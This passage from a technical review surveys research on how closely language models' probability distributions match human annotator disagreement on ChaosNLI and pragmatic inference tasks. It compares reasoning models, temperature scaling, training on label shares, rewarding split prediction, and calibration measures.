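On these items, all three kinds of model did worse than always guessing 50%. Ni and colleagues defined high disagreement as a minority of between a third and a half, so that guess would never be off by more than 17 points. Each kind of model had a larger average error than that on all five datasets, with or without examples. The reasoning models' main error on these items was therefore predicting too much agreement. They could still have ranked items by disagreement as well as the ordinary models did, and the comparison of variances showed no significant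 difference.

Ni and colleagues also read the reasoning behind 40 predictions on which R1 and DeepSeek's ordinary V3 model diverged. In 85% of cases, R1's reasoning focused on the annotation guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them the same way, while V3's covered how people with different backgrounds might react. This fits the idea that training on problems with one right answer teaches a model to look for one. However, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly only to the largest R1 model. It made the smaller ones by training existing models to imitate R1's written reasoning, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of verifiable rewards.

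Verbalised distributions were closer than sampled ones to the human distribution in 92.5% of 120 comparisons on the random items and 98.3% on the high-disagreement items. They also did better on the correlation of variances in 95% of comparisons. Sampling was better at finding the majority label, with verbalised distributions ahead in only 28% of comparisons. The prompts help to explain both results, because Ni and colleagues asked for the most likely human label in the sampling condition, and a model that follows this instruction perfectly gives the same answer every time.

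### Swapping the reasoning between models

The most detailed experiment on reasoning and ChaosNLI separates the effect of the written reasoning from the effect of the model that reads it. Chen and colleagues had seven open reasoning models write out their reasoning for each item. They then gave all seven texts to every model and recorded the scores it assigned to the answer letters. If the text determines the scores, the models should respond alike to the same text, whereas each model should keep its own pattern across texts if the scores depend on the model.

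On the MNLI items, the reasoning text explained 99.5% of the variance in accuracy. Most of this effect came from the end of the text. When Chen and colleagues kept only the first 60% of the reasoning, it explained 8.5% of the variance, and the first 90% explained 65%. The last sentences usually state a conclusion, such as "So, A must be the correct choice", and any model given this will pick A.

The distance from human judgements followed the opposite pattern, with the model explaining 83% of the variance and the text 9%. Chen and colleagues conclude that reasoning determines the top answer but has little influence on how a model divides probability among the alternatives. They also found that reasoning brought the distributions closer to people's in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset, even though accuracy on MNLI fell for five of the seven models.

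The published tables suggest that those distances are values of the divergence, without the square root, and that the distributions were nearly uniform. The values after reasoning, 0.072 to 0.083 on MNLI, may therefore not indicate a good match with human judgements, even though they are almost equal to the estimated human bound of 0.070.

| | Abductive NLI | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven models before reasoning | 0.094–0.112 | 0.124–0.145 | 0.077–0.095 |
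| Seven models after reasoning | 0.080–0.095 | 0.115–0.127 | 0.072–0.083 |
| Uniform baseline, distance | 0.321 | 0.383 | 0.302 |
| Uniform baseline, distance squared | 0.103 | 0.147 | 0.091 |
| Estimated human bound, distance | 0.042 | 0.061 | 0.070 |

The paper's formula includes the square root, but on all three datasets the models' scores before reasoning are close to the square of the uniform baseline's distance. Nearly uniform distributions would produce such scores if the root were left out of the calculation. The models' distributions must have been fairly flat, because Chen and colleagues divided each letter's raw score by the sum of the scores, and the raw scores were typically above 10. For example, scores of 20, 18 and 15 become 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28.

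By the triangle inequality, nearly uniform distributions cannot be as close to people's as the published figures imply. The distribution 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28 is only about 0.04 from uniform. People's judgements on MNLI are 0.302 from uniform on average, so a model with distributions like this one must be at least 0.26 from people on average. If the published scores are divergences, taking their square roots gives distances of roughly 0.27 to 0.29 between the models and people after reasoning, which is slightly better than a uniform guess and about four times the human bound.

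Dividing by the sum also complicates the finding that the model determines the distance. The result depends on the overall level of a model's raw scores, so some of the 83% could reflect that level. Chen and colleagues repeated the analysis with softmax at temperature 10, which removes that influence, and the model still explained 77%.

But a temperature of 10 also flattens the distributions. With ordinary softmax, a model would put nearly all its probability on A after the text "A must be the correct choice", so its distance from the human distribution would depend mostly on which answer the text had chosen. The experiment shows convincingly that reasoning determines which answer ranks first, but its evidence about the remaining probability comes from flattened scores, not the probabilities a model uses to generate text.

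### How reasoning changes "some" and "or"

Reasoning can also change which interpretation a model prefers. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by varying only how much a model reasons, not its parameters. In a typical item, a speaker says "Some boys play", and the model has to say whether the speaker believes that not all boys play. "Yes" is the pragmatic reading and "no" the literal one. Other items tested whether the model infers "not both" from "or", and how it interprets indirect answers, such as "I wore gloves" in reply to a question about leaving fingerprints.

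Reasoning made 30 of 40 open models interpret "some", "or" or both significantly more literally. The table shows the change in percentage points from the least to the most reasoning. For indirect answers, this is the change in accuracy.

| Model | "Some" | "Or" | Indirect answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | −28.2 | −36.4 | +6.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | −51.3 | −46.5 | +2.5 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −30.8 | −24.7 | +3.2 |
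| GPT-5 | −20.6 | −18.8 | +6.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +8.9 | +1.9 | +10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +21.2 | +10.6 | +2.5 |

Most of the gains on indirect answers in the table are within the margin of error, but other tests of context-dependent meaning gave clearer results. With reasoning, Qwen3 8B improved by 10.7 points on metaphors and 17.5 points on another set of indirect answers. More reasoning therefore makes models more literal mainly about words that also have a precise meaning in logic.

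Kou and colleagues interrupted the models' reasoning at different points and asked for an answer to find out when the reading changes. Qwen3 8B gave the pragmatic reading of "some" 36% of the time with no reasoning, 52% after 128 tokens, and 1% after it had finished reasoning. In about two-thirds of its reasoning texts, the model gave the pragmatic answer when interrupted early and the literal one when it finished. Qwen3 32B's rate of pragmatic answers also fell later in its reasoning, but it didn't rise first.

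The wording of the question matters a great deal. Claude Sonnet 4.6 became more pragmatic on yes-or-no questions but more literal when it had to choose whether the second sentence must be true, may be true or must be false. Much of its apparent gain came from answering "yes" more often, since its "yes" answers also increased when Kou and colleagues removed the speaker's sentence. When they reworded the question so that "no" was the pragmatic answer, reasoning made Qwen3 8B more pragmatic, by 22.7 points from near zero. Qwen3 8B still became more literal on the three-way question, which avoids yes and no, by 34 points for "some" and 14 for "or". But asking what must be true invites a more logical reading than asking what a speaker believes.

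Kou and colleagues recruited no human participants and did not run a planned test against human rates of inference for different words. The literal and "not all" readings are both defensible, so a more literal model isn't necessarily less accurate. But a rate of 1% is probably far from what people would give. Heyman and Schaeken's students chose the "not all" reading 57% of the time for sentences such as "Some oaks are trees", even though the literal reading was obviously true.

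### Why the results on reasoning conflict

Reasoning helped ordinary models estimate disagreement in the experiments by Ni and colleagues, but it made almost no difference on SimBench. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 when it could reason first, and GPT-4.1's fell from 34.6 to 33.1. OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 27.8 to 29.0 with more reasoning effort. Kamath and colleagues likewise found no significant change in any model's median likelihood ratings when they raised reasoning effort.

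The instructions may account for some of this. Ni and colleagues told the models to assess how much people might disagree and to consider cultural, social and linguistic reasons for it, so the models' written reasoning was directed at disagreement. Hu and colleagues suggest that on SimBench, reasoning led models to deliberate more rationally than people do when they answer quickly. SimBench also averages results across 20 very different datasets, so gains on some could cancel losses on others.

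The experiments on "some" and "or" test a different ability, because the models gave their own interpretation and did not predict other people's. After reasoning, a model could choose the literal reading and still estimate correctly that most people would take "some" to mean "not all". Nobody has yet asked the same models for both their own interpretation and an estimate of other people's. The shift towards literal readings is a problem for researchers who sample a reasoning model's answers as if they came from participants, but it may not affect those who ask the model what percentage of people would choose each reading.

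Comparing a reasoning model with an ordinary one also mixes the effect of reasoning about a particular question with the lasting effect of training. Kou and colleagues measured how the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 interpreted "some" at different stages of training, without letting it write any reasoning. The pragmatic reading fell from 76% in the base model to 40% after training on examples of written reasoning, and to 32% in the finished model. As this default became more literal, reasoning had less effect, lowering the pragmatic reading by 32 points at an intermediate stage but by less than 3 points at the end. Switching reasoning on and off in only the finished model would therefore suggest that it hardly matters, even though training the model to reason had already moved it towards the literal reading.

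The effect also varies with the developer's training method. In another family, Tülu 3, the main drop, from 46% to 14%, came during training on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, and later training with verifiable rewards left the figure unchanged. Reinforcement learning on mathematics, applied directly to the OLMo 3 base model, left the figure at 78%. In a version of Qwen2.5 7B trained on R1's written reasoning, it rose from 41% to 86%.

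## Methods that bring model distributions closer to human ones

Researchers can bring a model's distribution closer to the human one by rescaling its probabilities, training it on human judgements or putting human explanations in its prompt, all of which require human data. Most of the published gains were measured on items from the same dataset as that human data, judged by the same kind of annotators, so they give little evidence about how well the methods work on other tasks and populations. Researchers can also pool several models or add the Rational Speech Act model without human data, but neither method has matched people's distributions.

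### Temperature scaling

The cheapest method adjusts a single number. A researcher collects human judgement distributions for some items, tries different softmax temperatures T, and keeps the one that brings the model's probabilities closest to the human shares. The same T then applies to new items:

q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose a model gives entailment, neutral and contradiction scores of 20, 18 and 15 on two items that people judge differently.

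| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, item 1 | 55% | 40% | 5% |
| People, item 2 | 30% | 60% | 10% |
| Model at temperature 1 | 88% | 12% | 1% |
| Model at temperature 4 | 53% | 32% | 15% |

A temperature of about 4 gives the lowest average KL divergence across the two items. On item 1, where the model had the right order but was too confident, total variation falls from 0.33 to 0.10. On item 2 it falls from 0.58 to 0.28, which is still slightly worse than a uniform guess (0.27). Temperature scaling divides the scores by a positive number, which never changes their order, so on item 2 entailment stays more probable than neutral at every temperature, although twice as many people chose neutral. With only two possible answers, scaling also can't change which items the model is most uncertain about.

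The method also works on percentages that the model writes out when a service hides the token scores. The researcher raises each percentage to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 100. At a temperature of 2, percentages of 90, 9 and 1 become about 70, 22 and 7. An answer with 0% stays at 0%, so the researcher has to replace zeros with a small number first.

A few dozen items may be enough to fit a temperature, since it is a single number, but the fitted value depends on how much people disagree about those items. A temperature that suits the disputed SNLI and MNLI items in ChaosNLI would probably make a model too uncertain on an ordinary sample of items.

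### Training on label shares

Ordinary training gives the model one label m for each item and minimizes −ln q_m. Training on label shares uses every annotator's answer:

L = −Σ_i p_i ln q_i = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p), the entropy of the human distribution, does not depend on the model, so the loss is lowest when q equals p. On an item with a 55/40/5 split, a model that matches the human split has a loss of 0.85, while one that puts 99% on entailment and divides the rest evenly has a loss of 2.39. If training used only the majority label, the overconfident model would have the lower loss, at 0.01 compared with 0.60.

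In *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation*, Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues (2025) compared 14 training methods on six datasets. Two of the simplest did best in most cases. One was training on label shares with the loss above, and the other was repeated labelling, which turns each annotator's label into a separate training example. Both beat methods that directly optimized the evaluation measures.

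Training on each person's label as a separate example is mathematically almost the same as training on the share of people who chose each answer. If 50 people split 27, 20 and 3 across three answers, the total loss on the 50 separate examples is 50 times the loss on shares of 54%, 40% and 6%. Training on separate examples takes longer and gives more weight to items with more labels.

To compare trained models, Kurniawan and colleagues propose soft accuracy. For each answer, it takes the smaller of two numbers, the share of people who chose it and the model's probability for it, and then adds up the results. For single-label tasks, this equals one minus the total variation distance between the two distributions. If people split 50/50 between two answers and a model predicts 20/80, its soft accuracy is 0.70. Subtracting the Jensen-Shannon divergence from 1 would make the same prediction look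 better, with a score above 0.9.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Point Judgment*, trained two open models to match the share of annotators who chose each label, using SNLI and MNLI items with five annotations each. Their loss combined the KL divergence with a smaller term for the majority label. Five annotations give only a rough estimate of the true shares, so at each step they also searched near the observed shares for the distribution that the model fitted worst, and trained on that. The table shows the KL divergence on test items.

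| | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B before training | 2.08 | 1.77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, majority labels | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, label shares | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| Llama 3.1 8B before training | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, majority labels | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, label shares | 0.32 | 0.26 |

Before training, Qwen did worse than a uniform guess over three labels, which has a KL divergence of at most 1.10 in natural logarithms. Accuracy after training on shares was within 0.4 percentage points of accuracy after training on majority labels. Most of the gain came from the shares themselves. On MNLI, leaving out the search for the worst distribution raised Qwen's divergence only from 0.23 to 0.25, while leaving out the KL term raised it to 0.78.

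The test shares also came from about five people per item. Panels this small are often unanimous by chance, so these scores are not comparable with those on ChaosNLI. Chen, Zhang and colleagues added random errors to the test shares and found that the scores changed little. This shows that the scores are robust to noisy labels, but the items still came from the datasets used in training.

### Rewarding a model for predicting the split

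Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SHALA-LLM*, used reinforcement learning to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni 7B on the SNLI and MNLI parts of ChaosNLI. The model wrote a percentage for each label and received a reward for matching the human shares:

r = H̃(p) × [1 − D(p, q)]

H̃(p) is the entropy of people's answers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and D is the Jensen-Shannon distance. Rewarding the most popular label narrows a model's distribution, but this reward is highest when the model's response matches the distribution of human answers.

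| | Jensen-Shannon distance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.375 | 60% |
| Reward for the majority label | 0.477 | 70% |
| Reward for matching the shares, without H̃(p) | 0.192 | 74% |
| Reward for matching the shares, with H̃(p) | 0.181 | 77% |

Rewarding the majority label made the model more accurate but moved it further from people's distributions. Rewarding the shares improved both.

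The benefit of giving more weight to divisive items is doubtful. The training algorithm generates four responses to an item, subtracts their average reward from each one's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. All four responses have the same H̃(p) and therefore the same weight, so this normalization almost cancels the weight out. Each result also comes from a single training run, so the difference between 0.192 and 0.181 could be due to chance.

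In one of the paper's examples, the model recognizes disagreement but still gets the split wrong. In the text, economists got tired of clever analyses and turned to data collection, and the statement is that they got tired of both. People split 45/17/38 between entailment, neutral and contradiction. Before training, the model put 100% on contradiction. After training, its output included a comment that there were several valid interpretations, and it gave 20/50/30, with half of the probability on neutral, the least popular label. Its total variation distance from the human split fell from 0.62 to 0.33, but a uniform guess would have scored 0.16.

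The trained model's average distance of 0.181 is more than twice the distance between two groups of people. Training used about 2,000 items with 100 labels each, which would cost roughly $10,000 at the rate ChaosNLI paid. The test items came from the same crowd and the same two source datasets as the training items. SNLI's writers wrote three statements for each caption, so a random split may have put statements about the same caption in both the training and test sets. Wu and colleagues also improved the model's predictions of emotion labels, but again by training on labels for that task.

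A model trained on labels from one group of annotators learns that group's habits, and there is little evidence on how well its predictions match other groups' judgements. The related study *On the Interplay between Human Label Variation and Model Fairness* (Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues, 2025) found that training on labels that differ between annotators improved fairness in certain configurations.

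### Adding explanations to the prompt

In *Seeing the Big through the Small*, Chen and colleagues tested whether a few explained judgements could replace 100 labels. They used 341 MNLI items from ChaosNLI that had exactly four explanations from the VariErr annotators. Each explanation went into the prompt as a comment ending with "so I choose" and the label. The prompts included either all four comments, in each of the 24 possible orders, or one comment at a time. The researchers then took the model's scores for the answer letters and averaged the resulting distributions.

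*A Rose by Any Other Name* used explanations that the models wrote. In one version, the model wrote explanations for the labels that human annotators had chosen. In another, which used no human data, it wrote one explanation for each of the three labels.

The table gives the Jensen-Shannon distance from ChaosNLI, where lower is better, followed by the distance correlation, where higher is better. On these items, a uniform guess scores 0.307 and 0, and the four VariErr annotators' labels alone score 0.282 and 0.688.

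| Model and conversion of scores | No explanations | Human explanations | Model's explanations of human labels | Model's explanations, no human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral, softmax at temperature 20 | 0.292 / 0.593 | 0.208 / 0.709 | | |
| Llama 3, softmax at temperature 20 | 0.245 / 0.677 | 0.237 / 0.802 | | |
| Llama 3, scores divided by their sum | 0.262 / 0.689 | 0.250 / 0.771 | 0.247 / 0.760 | 0.278 / 0.744 |
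| GPT-4o, softmax at temperature 10 | 0.263 / 0.703 | 0.207 / 0.769 | 0.209 / 0.761 | 0.242 / 0.752 |

The first two rows come from Chen and colleagues, who put one comment in the prompt at a time. The other rows come from *A Rose by Any Other Name*. All these conversions flatten the models' distributions.

Distance correlation measures whether, across all pairs of items, those with very different human distributions also have very different model distributions. On average, Mixtral with explanations was closer to the human distributions than Llama 3 was (0.208 against 0.237), but its distance correlation was lower, meaning it was worse at reproducing how the items differ from one another.

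Like the correlation of variances, distance correlation ignores swapped labels, so researchers still need to report the distance as well.

Model-written explanations worked about as well as human ones when they explained labels that people had chosen. Without human labels, they brought GPT-4o's distributions closer to human ones but moved Llama 3's further away. The content of the explanations also mattered, since Llama 3's results became much worse when the researchers kept the human labels but used explanations from unrelated items. But irrelevant text may itself worsen a model's results, so this doesn't show how well the model would do with the labels alone.

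The method needs human labels for every new item, unless a researcher uses the resulting distributions to train another model. Chen and colleagues tried this with RoBERTa. They first trained it on MNLI's single labels, then on distributions for the 341 items, and tested it on other MNLI items from ChaosNLI.

| Source of the distributions for the 341 items | KL divergence on new items |
|---|---|
| One official label | 2.60 |
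| Four VariErr labels | 0.59 |
| Uniform guess, no training | 0.36 |
| Five MNLI labels | 0.29 |
| Llama 3 without explanations | 0.27 |
| Llama 3 with human explanations | 0.24 |
| 100 ChaosNLI labels | 0.20 |

These figures are three times the published divergences, which seem to be averages over the three labels. The published cross-entropies agree with the larger values.

A small classifier trained on a few hundred well-labelled items can therefore predict how human judgements split on new items much better than a uniform guess, at least within one dataset. Llama 3's flattened distributions were a reasonable substitute for the 100 labels, and the explanations improved them slightly.

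The follow-up also tested such classifiers on ANLI, a set of NLI items that people wrote to fool earlier models. On the first part of ANLI, RoBERTa's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, was 0.29 after ordinary MNLI training, 0.40 with the VariErr labels alone, and 0.41 with Llama 3's explanations of those labels. ANLI has only one correct label per item, so the test shows that some accuracy transfers but not whether the predicted spread does.

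### Steering the model's internal activations

Researchers can also work on activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* starts from three versions of a sentence, such as "Some pets prefer to sleep in the sun" and the same sentence with "all" and "not all". Subtracting the activations for "all" from those for "not all" gives a direction v. The method adds a multiple of v to the activations for "some":

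h′ = h + αv

A larger α pushes more strongly towards the pragmatic reading. The study covered 121 pairs of weaker and stronger words in four open models. A reading counted as pragmatic if the shifted activations were more similar to those for "not all" than to those for "all".

Steering with the same α for every word pair made pragmatic readings much more common but removed the differences between pairs. The correlation between the pairs' scores before and after steering was between −0.02 and 0.05. When α depended on the pair's grade (one of five), the correlation was between 0.27 and 0.39.

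The grades came from earlier research on how readily people draw each inference, so the researcher supplied much of the variation in the method's output. Some grades also look wrong. For example, "warm" and "hot" are in the second-strongest group, although the paper mentions them as a pair that rarely triggers the inference.

The study shifted the activations after extracting them, so the models' answers never changed, which is the larger problem for someone who needs a distribution. A practical version would have to add v while the model answers, fit α to human inference rates for some word pairs, and test that value on others.

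### Correcting averages with a human sample

Some researchers only need an average over many texts, for instance how often readers would find a statement justified. They can have people label a random sample, measure the model's average error there and subtract it from the model's average for the whole collection. Wang and Li (2026), in *Beyond Hard Labels*, use a version that gives each text a corrected value:

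Ỹ_i = g_i + (S_i / π_i) × (Y_i − g_i)

g_i is the model's estimate, Y_i is the human answer, S_i is 1 if people labelled the text and 0 otherwise, and π_i is the chance that the text was in the sample. For a fixed set of model estimates, the mean of the corrected values is unbiased even if the model is poor, and a better model makes it more precise.

Individual corrected values are not meaningful on their own. If the model gives a text 0.9, the human answer is 0 and the text had a 10% chance of being selected, the corrected value is 0.9 − 0.9/0.1, or −8.1. The method therefore cannot show how people would split on a particular item.

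Wang and Li tested this approach with GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B on news sentences, online comments and reports of protests. They asked the models for percentages and estimated how the human labels varied between sources, platforms, years or regions. The version that also used the human sample to learn how the percentages relate to human labels had 8% to 21% less error than the same human labels alone. Error usually shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, so this is like having roughly 20% to 60% more human labels. Simply subtracting the models' errors was less reliable, and on the online comments it did worse than the human labels alone for two of the three models.

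Keeping the percentages also worked better than using only the top label in all nine combinations of model and dataset, with both kinds of correction. The human target was a single category per text, but the same formula works if Y_i is the share of people who chose an answer.

The correction applies only to the collection and population the researcher sampled, so a new collection or group of readers requires a new sample.

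### A team with 50 labels for each of 200 items

Suppose a team wants to know how people's judgements would divide on each of 5,000 text-statement pairs, but can afford 50 labels each for only 200 of them. At ChaosNLI's rate, those 10,000 labels would cost about $500. The team should choose the 200 pairs at random and recruit annotators from the population whose judgements it wants to predict.

For those 200 pairs, the team should use the human shares. With three possible answers, shares from 50 people typically have a Jensen-Shannon distance of about 0.06 from the population's true shares, far less than the distance for any of the models above.

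A sensible starting point for the other 4,800 pairs is to ask a large instruction-tuned model for percentages and fit a temperature to them. If the model favours one label throughout, as the models in Kohli's experiment favoured contradiction, the team can also fit a constant for each label. Unlike a temperature, these constants can change how the answers rank, but they make the same adjustment to every item.

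A small classifier trained on label shares is worth trying as an alternative, given RoBERTa's results with 341 items. To compare the two methods, the team can fit each on 160 pairs, test it on the remaining 40, and repeat until every pair has been in the test set once. Both should beat a baseline that always predicts the overall label shares. The team should also check whether the predicted entropies correlate with the human ones. If the distances have a standard deviation of about 0.1 across pairs, the average over 200 pairs has a standard error of 0.007, so a difference of 0.01 between the methods may be chance.

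If the classifier looks promising, the team could instead keep 50 labels on each of 100 pairs for testing and spread the other 5,000 labels over 1,000 training pairs, five on each. The training loss is linear in the human shares, so random errors in them tend to average out over many items, but errors in the test shares would make it harder to see which items divide people.

The same 200 pairs can be used to correct the model's overall averages. Suppose the model's average for entailment is 48% over all 5,000 pairs. On the labelled pairs, its average is 46% and the human average is 41%, so the model is 5 points too high. Subtracting those 5 points from 48% gives a corrected estimate of 43%. If the model's errors on individual pairs have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of this estimate is about 1.4 points. With the human labels alone, it would be about 2.1 points if the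 human shares have a standard deviation of 30 points.

Explanations are a poor fit for this team because the versions that worked best need human labels on every pair. If neither the percentages nor the classifier clearly beats the overall label shares, buying more labels may be better. Labels from ten people per pair would typically come within about 0.14 of the true shares, while the best methods on ChaosNLI were 0.17 to 0.21 away. Ten labels on each of the remaining 4,800 pairs would cost about $2,400 at the same rate.

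## What the gap does and does not show about a model

Rescaling a model's probabilities or training it on human labels can narrow the gap without showing what caused it. Suppose that 60 of 100 people judge that a text entails a statement, the other 40 choose neutral, and a model gives entailment a probability of 97%. The model may have no information about how people divide, or it may have that information and still answer with the most likely label. The 97% may be a degree of confidence that entailment is correct, rather than an estimate of how many people would choose it. The researchers may also have measured the model badly. Each explanation leads to different predictions about what happens when a researcher changes the question, and more than one can be true of the same model.

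### The model lacks the information

Hardly any training text records how readers divide over what a sentence implies. If a model lacks this information, no way of asking will recover the 60/40 split, and a request for percentages will produce much the same figures for this item as for one on which 95 people agree.

Some models do behave like this. In *Bridging the Gap* (2025), models asked to predict the share of each label gave answers that varied little and were often 90/10 or 80/20. In experiments by Ni and colleagues, models' estimates for divisive items were further off than a constant guess of 50%. Wu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ChaosNLI, and before training, the percentages it wrote were slightly worse than a uniform guess.

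Larger and newer models seem to have at least some information about how much people agree. Wang and Li found that people agreed more about news sentences for which GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 gave more concentrated percentages. For Qwen3-32B, the relationship was weaker, and agreement did not rise steadily as the percentages became more concentrated.

A small average distance between a model's percentages and people's answers does not show that the model has information about how those people answer. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, asked a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model for percentages on questions from the World Values Survey and compared them with the answers from 66 countries and regions. Mongolia was the second-closest match, although the model was trained on almost no Mongolian text. The prompt named no country, so the model's percentages were the same in every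 comparison. Mongolia matched closely because its people's answers were spread almost evenly, and the model's percentages tended to be too. A better test is whether the percentages rise and fall with people's answers from item to item.

### The model gives its best answer

Wagner and Abend argue that a model asked for a label should give the best one, regardless of what it could report about other people's choices. If they are right, the 97% should fall to about 60% when a researcher asks how 100 people would answer.

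A model's probability of replying "heads" can be far from the chance of heads it would state if asked. In *Certain but not Probable?*, Toney-Wails and Wails (2025) told GPT-4.1 and a DeepSeek model to flip a coin and reply only with the result. Both replied "heads" in all ten runs. Even when the prompt called the coin fair, the average probability of that reply was at least 99.8%. The researchers did not ask the models for the chance of heads, but both would almost certainly have said 50% for a fair coin.

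Meister and colleagues reported that GPT-4's error on survey questions was much smaller when it wrote percentages, which also supports this explanation. In the same experiments, simulated sequences of answers had a larger error than written percentages, by 9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and by 44% for Anthropic's Opus. This difference varies too much between models for sampling error to be the only cause.

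If a model simply chose the best answer, that answer should also get the highest percentage when the model writes percentages for all the options. Liu and colleagues checked this with three open models that had to answer as typical members of national groups. The top answers from the two methods differed on 37% of the questions, and neither method was consistently closer to the answer that most people gave. The written percentages were quite flat, so many of these mismatches may involve options only a few points apart. Still, the models were evidently not just choosing the option to which they gave the highest percentage.

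### The probabilities express confidence

The 97% could instead be an estimate of how likely entailment is to be the correct label. Someone can be sure of a reading while knowing that others disagree, and the annotators Riedler and colleagues questioned were fairly confident even when their group split three to two. If the model's probabilities express confidence, they should track its mistakes more closely than they track human disagreement. They should be low for obscure facts on which informed people agree, and can be high for sentences that divide readers.

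*From Answers to Interpretations* (2026) explains why a model's answers alone cannot separate ambiguity from missing knowledge. The question "Who won the championship in 2024?" can produce varied answers because it does not say which championship. A clear question about an obscure fact can also produce varied answers if the model has not learned the fact. Two readings of an ambiguous question can also lead to the same answer, which hides the ambiguity. The paper therefore measures ambiguity from the interpretations of a question instead of the answers to it. According to *Mind the Ambiguity* (2026), earlier research found that uncertainty measures that work on clear questions do much worse on ambiguous ones.

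Output probabilities can also be poor measures of confidence. In an example from *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a model's sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed but were wrong, although its internal activations lay near a direction associated with uncertainty. A probability of 99.8% for "heads" is far too high as a degree of confidence that a fair coin will land heads. It might be confidence that "heads" is an acceptable reply, which is hard to distinguish from a choice of best answer.

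A researcher could use two more prompts to test whether a 97% probability on the answer letter reflects a choice of answer or confidence in it. One would ask for the probability that entailment is correct, and the other would ask how 100 people would split. If the responses are 70% and 60/40, the 97% on the letter reflects a choice, since it matches neither figure. If they are 97% and 60/40, the probability on the letter may well express confidence. If both are 97%, the model probably lacks information about the split.

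### The test mismeasures the model

Researchers can change the size of the gap without changing the model. In some of the studies above, models saw only the technical names of the labels, so they answered a slightly different question from ChaosNLI's annotators. The gap also depends on which annotators are asked. The item about river gods in a museum drew different answers in MNLI and LiveNLI, which used different questions and different annotators, so a model whose probabilities are far from one group's answers may be close to those of another, equally reasonable group.

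*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) shows how much the conversion to probabilities can matter. Dogah fitted two softmax temperatures for each of three small BERT-type classifiers, the first to single labels and the second to the shares of annotators who chose each label, then measured the squared error on held-out ChaosNLI items. On the MNLI items, the errors were between 0.232 and 0.302 with the first temperature and between 0.158 and 0.169 with the second. A uniform guess scores about 0.21, so all three classifiers did worse than guessing with the first temperature and better with the second. The comparison probably overstates the effect of the labels, because Dogah fitted the second temperature on ChaosNLI's disputed items and the first on a separate validation set.

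If the gap came mainly from mismeasurement, some reasonable prompt and conversion should close it, or a crowd recruited elsewhere should differ from ChaosNLI's annotators about as much as the models do. Different prompts and conversions have narrowed the gap but not closed it. ChaosNLI's second group of annotators came from the same kind of workforce as the first, so it provides no evidence about crowds recruited elsewhere.

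The best-answer explanation has the strongest support for large instruction-tuned models, because asking them for percentages removes much of their error on surveys. The remaining error probably comes from missing information and from the test itself. How much each contributes on pragmatic items will remain unknown until someone publishes the percentages that leading models give for ChaosNLI.

### Calibration to the majority label

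Some researchers have tried to assess a model's probabilities on disputed items by checking their calibration. The usual measure is expected calibration error. It sorts predictions into bins by the probability of the model's top answer, then compares the average probability in each bin with the share of answers that were correct:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of predictions in bin m, and N is the total. In *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022) argue that this measure fails if "correct" means agreeing with the majority of annotators.

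If people split 60/40 on every item in a set, a model that matches them exactly gives the majority label a probability of 60% each time. When the majority label is counted as correct, this model has 100% accuracy but only 60% confidence, so its calibration error is 0.4. A model that gives the majority label 100% has no calibration error, although it misplaces 40% of its probability on every item. The first model could improve its calibration only by matching people less closely.

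Baan and colleagues showed the same effect on the SNLI part of ChaosNLI. A hypothetical classifier that copied the annotators' label proportions had a calibration error of 0.25, compared with 0.14 for RoBERTa. Temperature scaling reduced RoBERTa's calibration error to 0.03, but its average total variation distance from the annotators fell only from 0.26 to 0.22. Scaling removed some very large errors but also left fewer items on which RoBERTa matched the annotators almost exactly.

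RoBERTa's good calibration score was partly a coincidence. The copying classifier's error of 0.25 implies that the majority label had an average share of about 75%, and RoBERTa's accuracy was 74%. Matching its average confidence to its accuracy therefore also brought it close to the average majority share, even if it could not identify the items people disagreed on. Baan and colleagues recommend comparing the model with people item by item, using total variation, the difference in entropy, and whether both rank the labels in the same order. RoBERTa's full ranking matched people's on 62% of the items.

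Wagner and Abend object that this argument equates what people judge to be true with what is true. On factual questions that people judge independently, a 60% majority is right far more often than 60% of the time, so a model that assigns the majority answer only 60% probability is underconfident and should get a high calibration error. The case against calibration therefore holds for items where no separate fact settles the answer, such as the parachute item.

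Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, still use calibration error but score each prediction against a randomly chosen annotator's label. On the 60/40 items, the model that matches people is then right 60% of the time and has no calibration error, while the model that always gives 100% has an error of 0.4.

Tao and colleagues also showed that calibrating to majority labels can make a model's probabilities match the spread of annotators' judgements less well. They simulated a task with two groups of clear cases and one group on which annotators split 70/30. Fitting a temperature to the majority labels gave a value of 0.62, which made the model more confident. This reduced the calibration error on those labels from 3.3% to 1.1% but raised the error on randomly chosen annotators' labels from 6.3% to 9.6%. On real data, fitting to one random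 annotator's label per item worked as well as fitting to the share of annotators who chose each label, so the remedy does not require several labels per item.

Even the corrected measure can miss errors that cancel out. Suppose human judgements split 70/30 on half the items and 50/50 on the other half. A model that always ranks the majority label first and gives its top label 60% has no calibration error, even though it is 10 points off on every item.

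### Confidence or human variation

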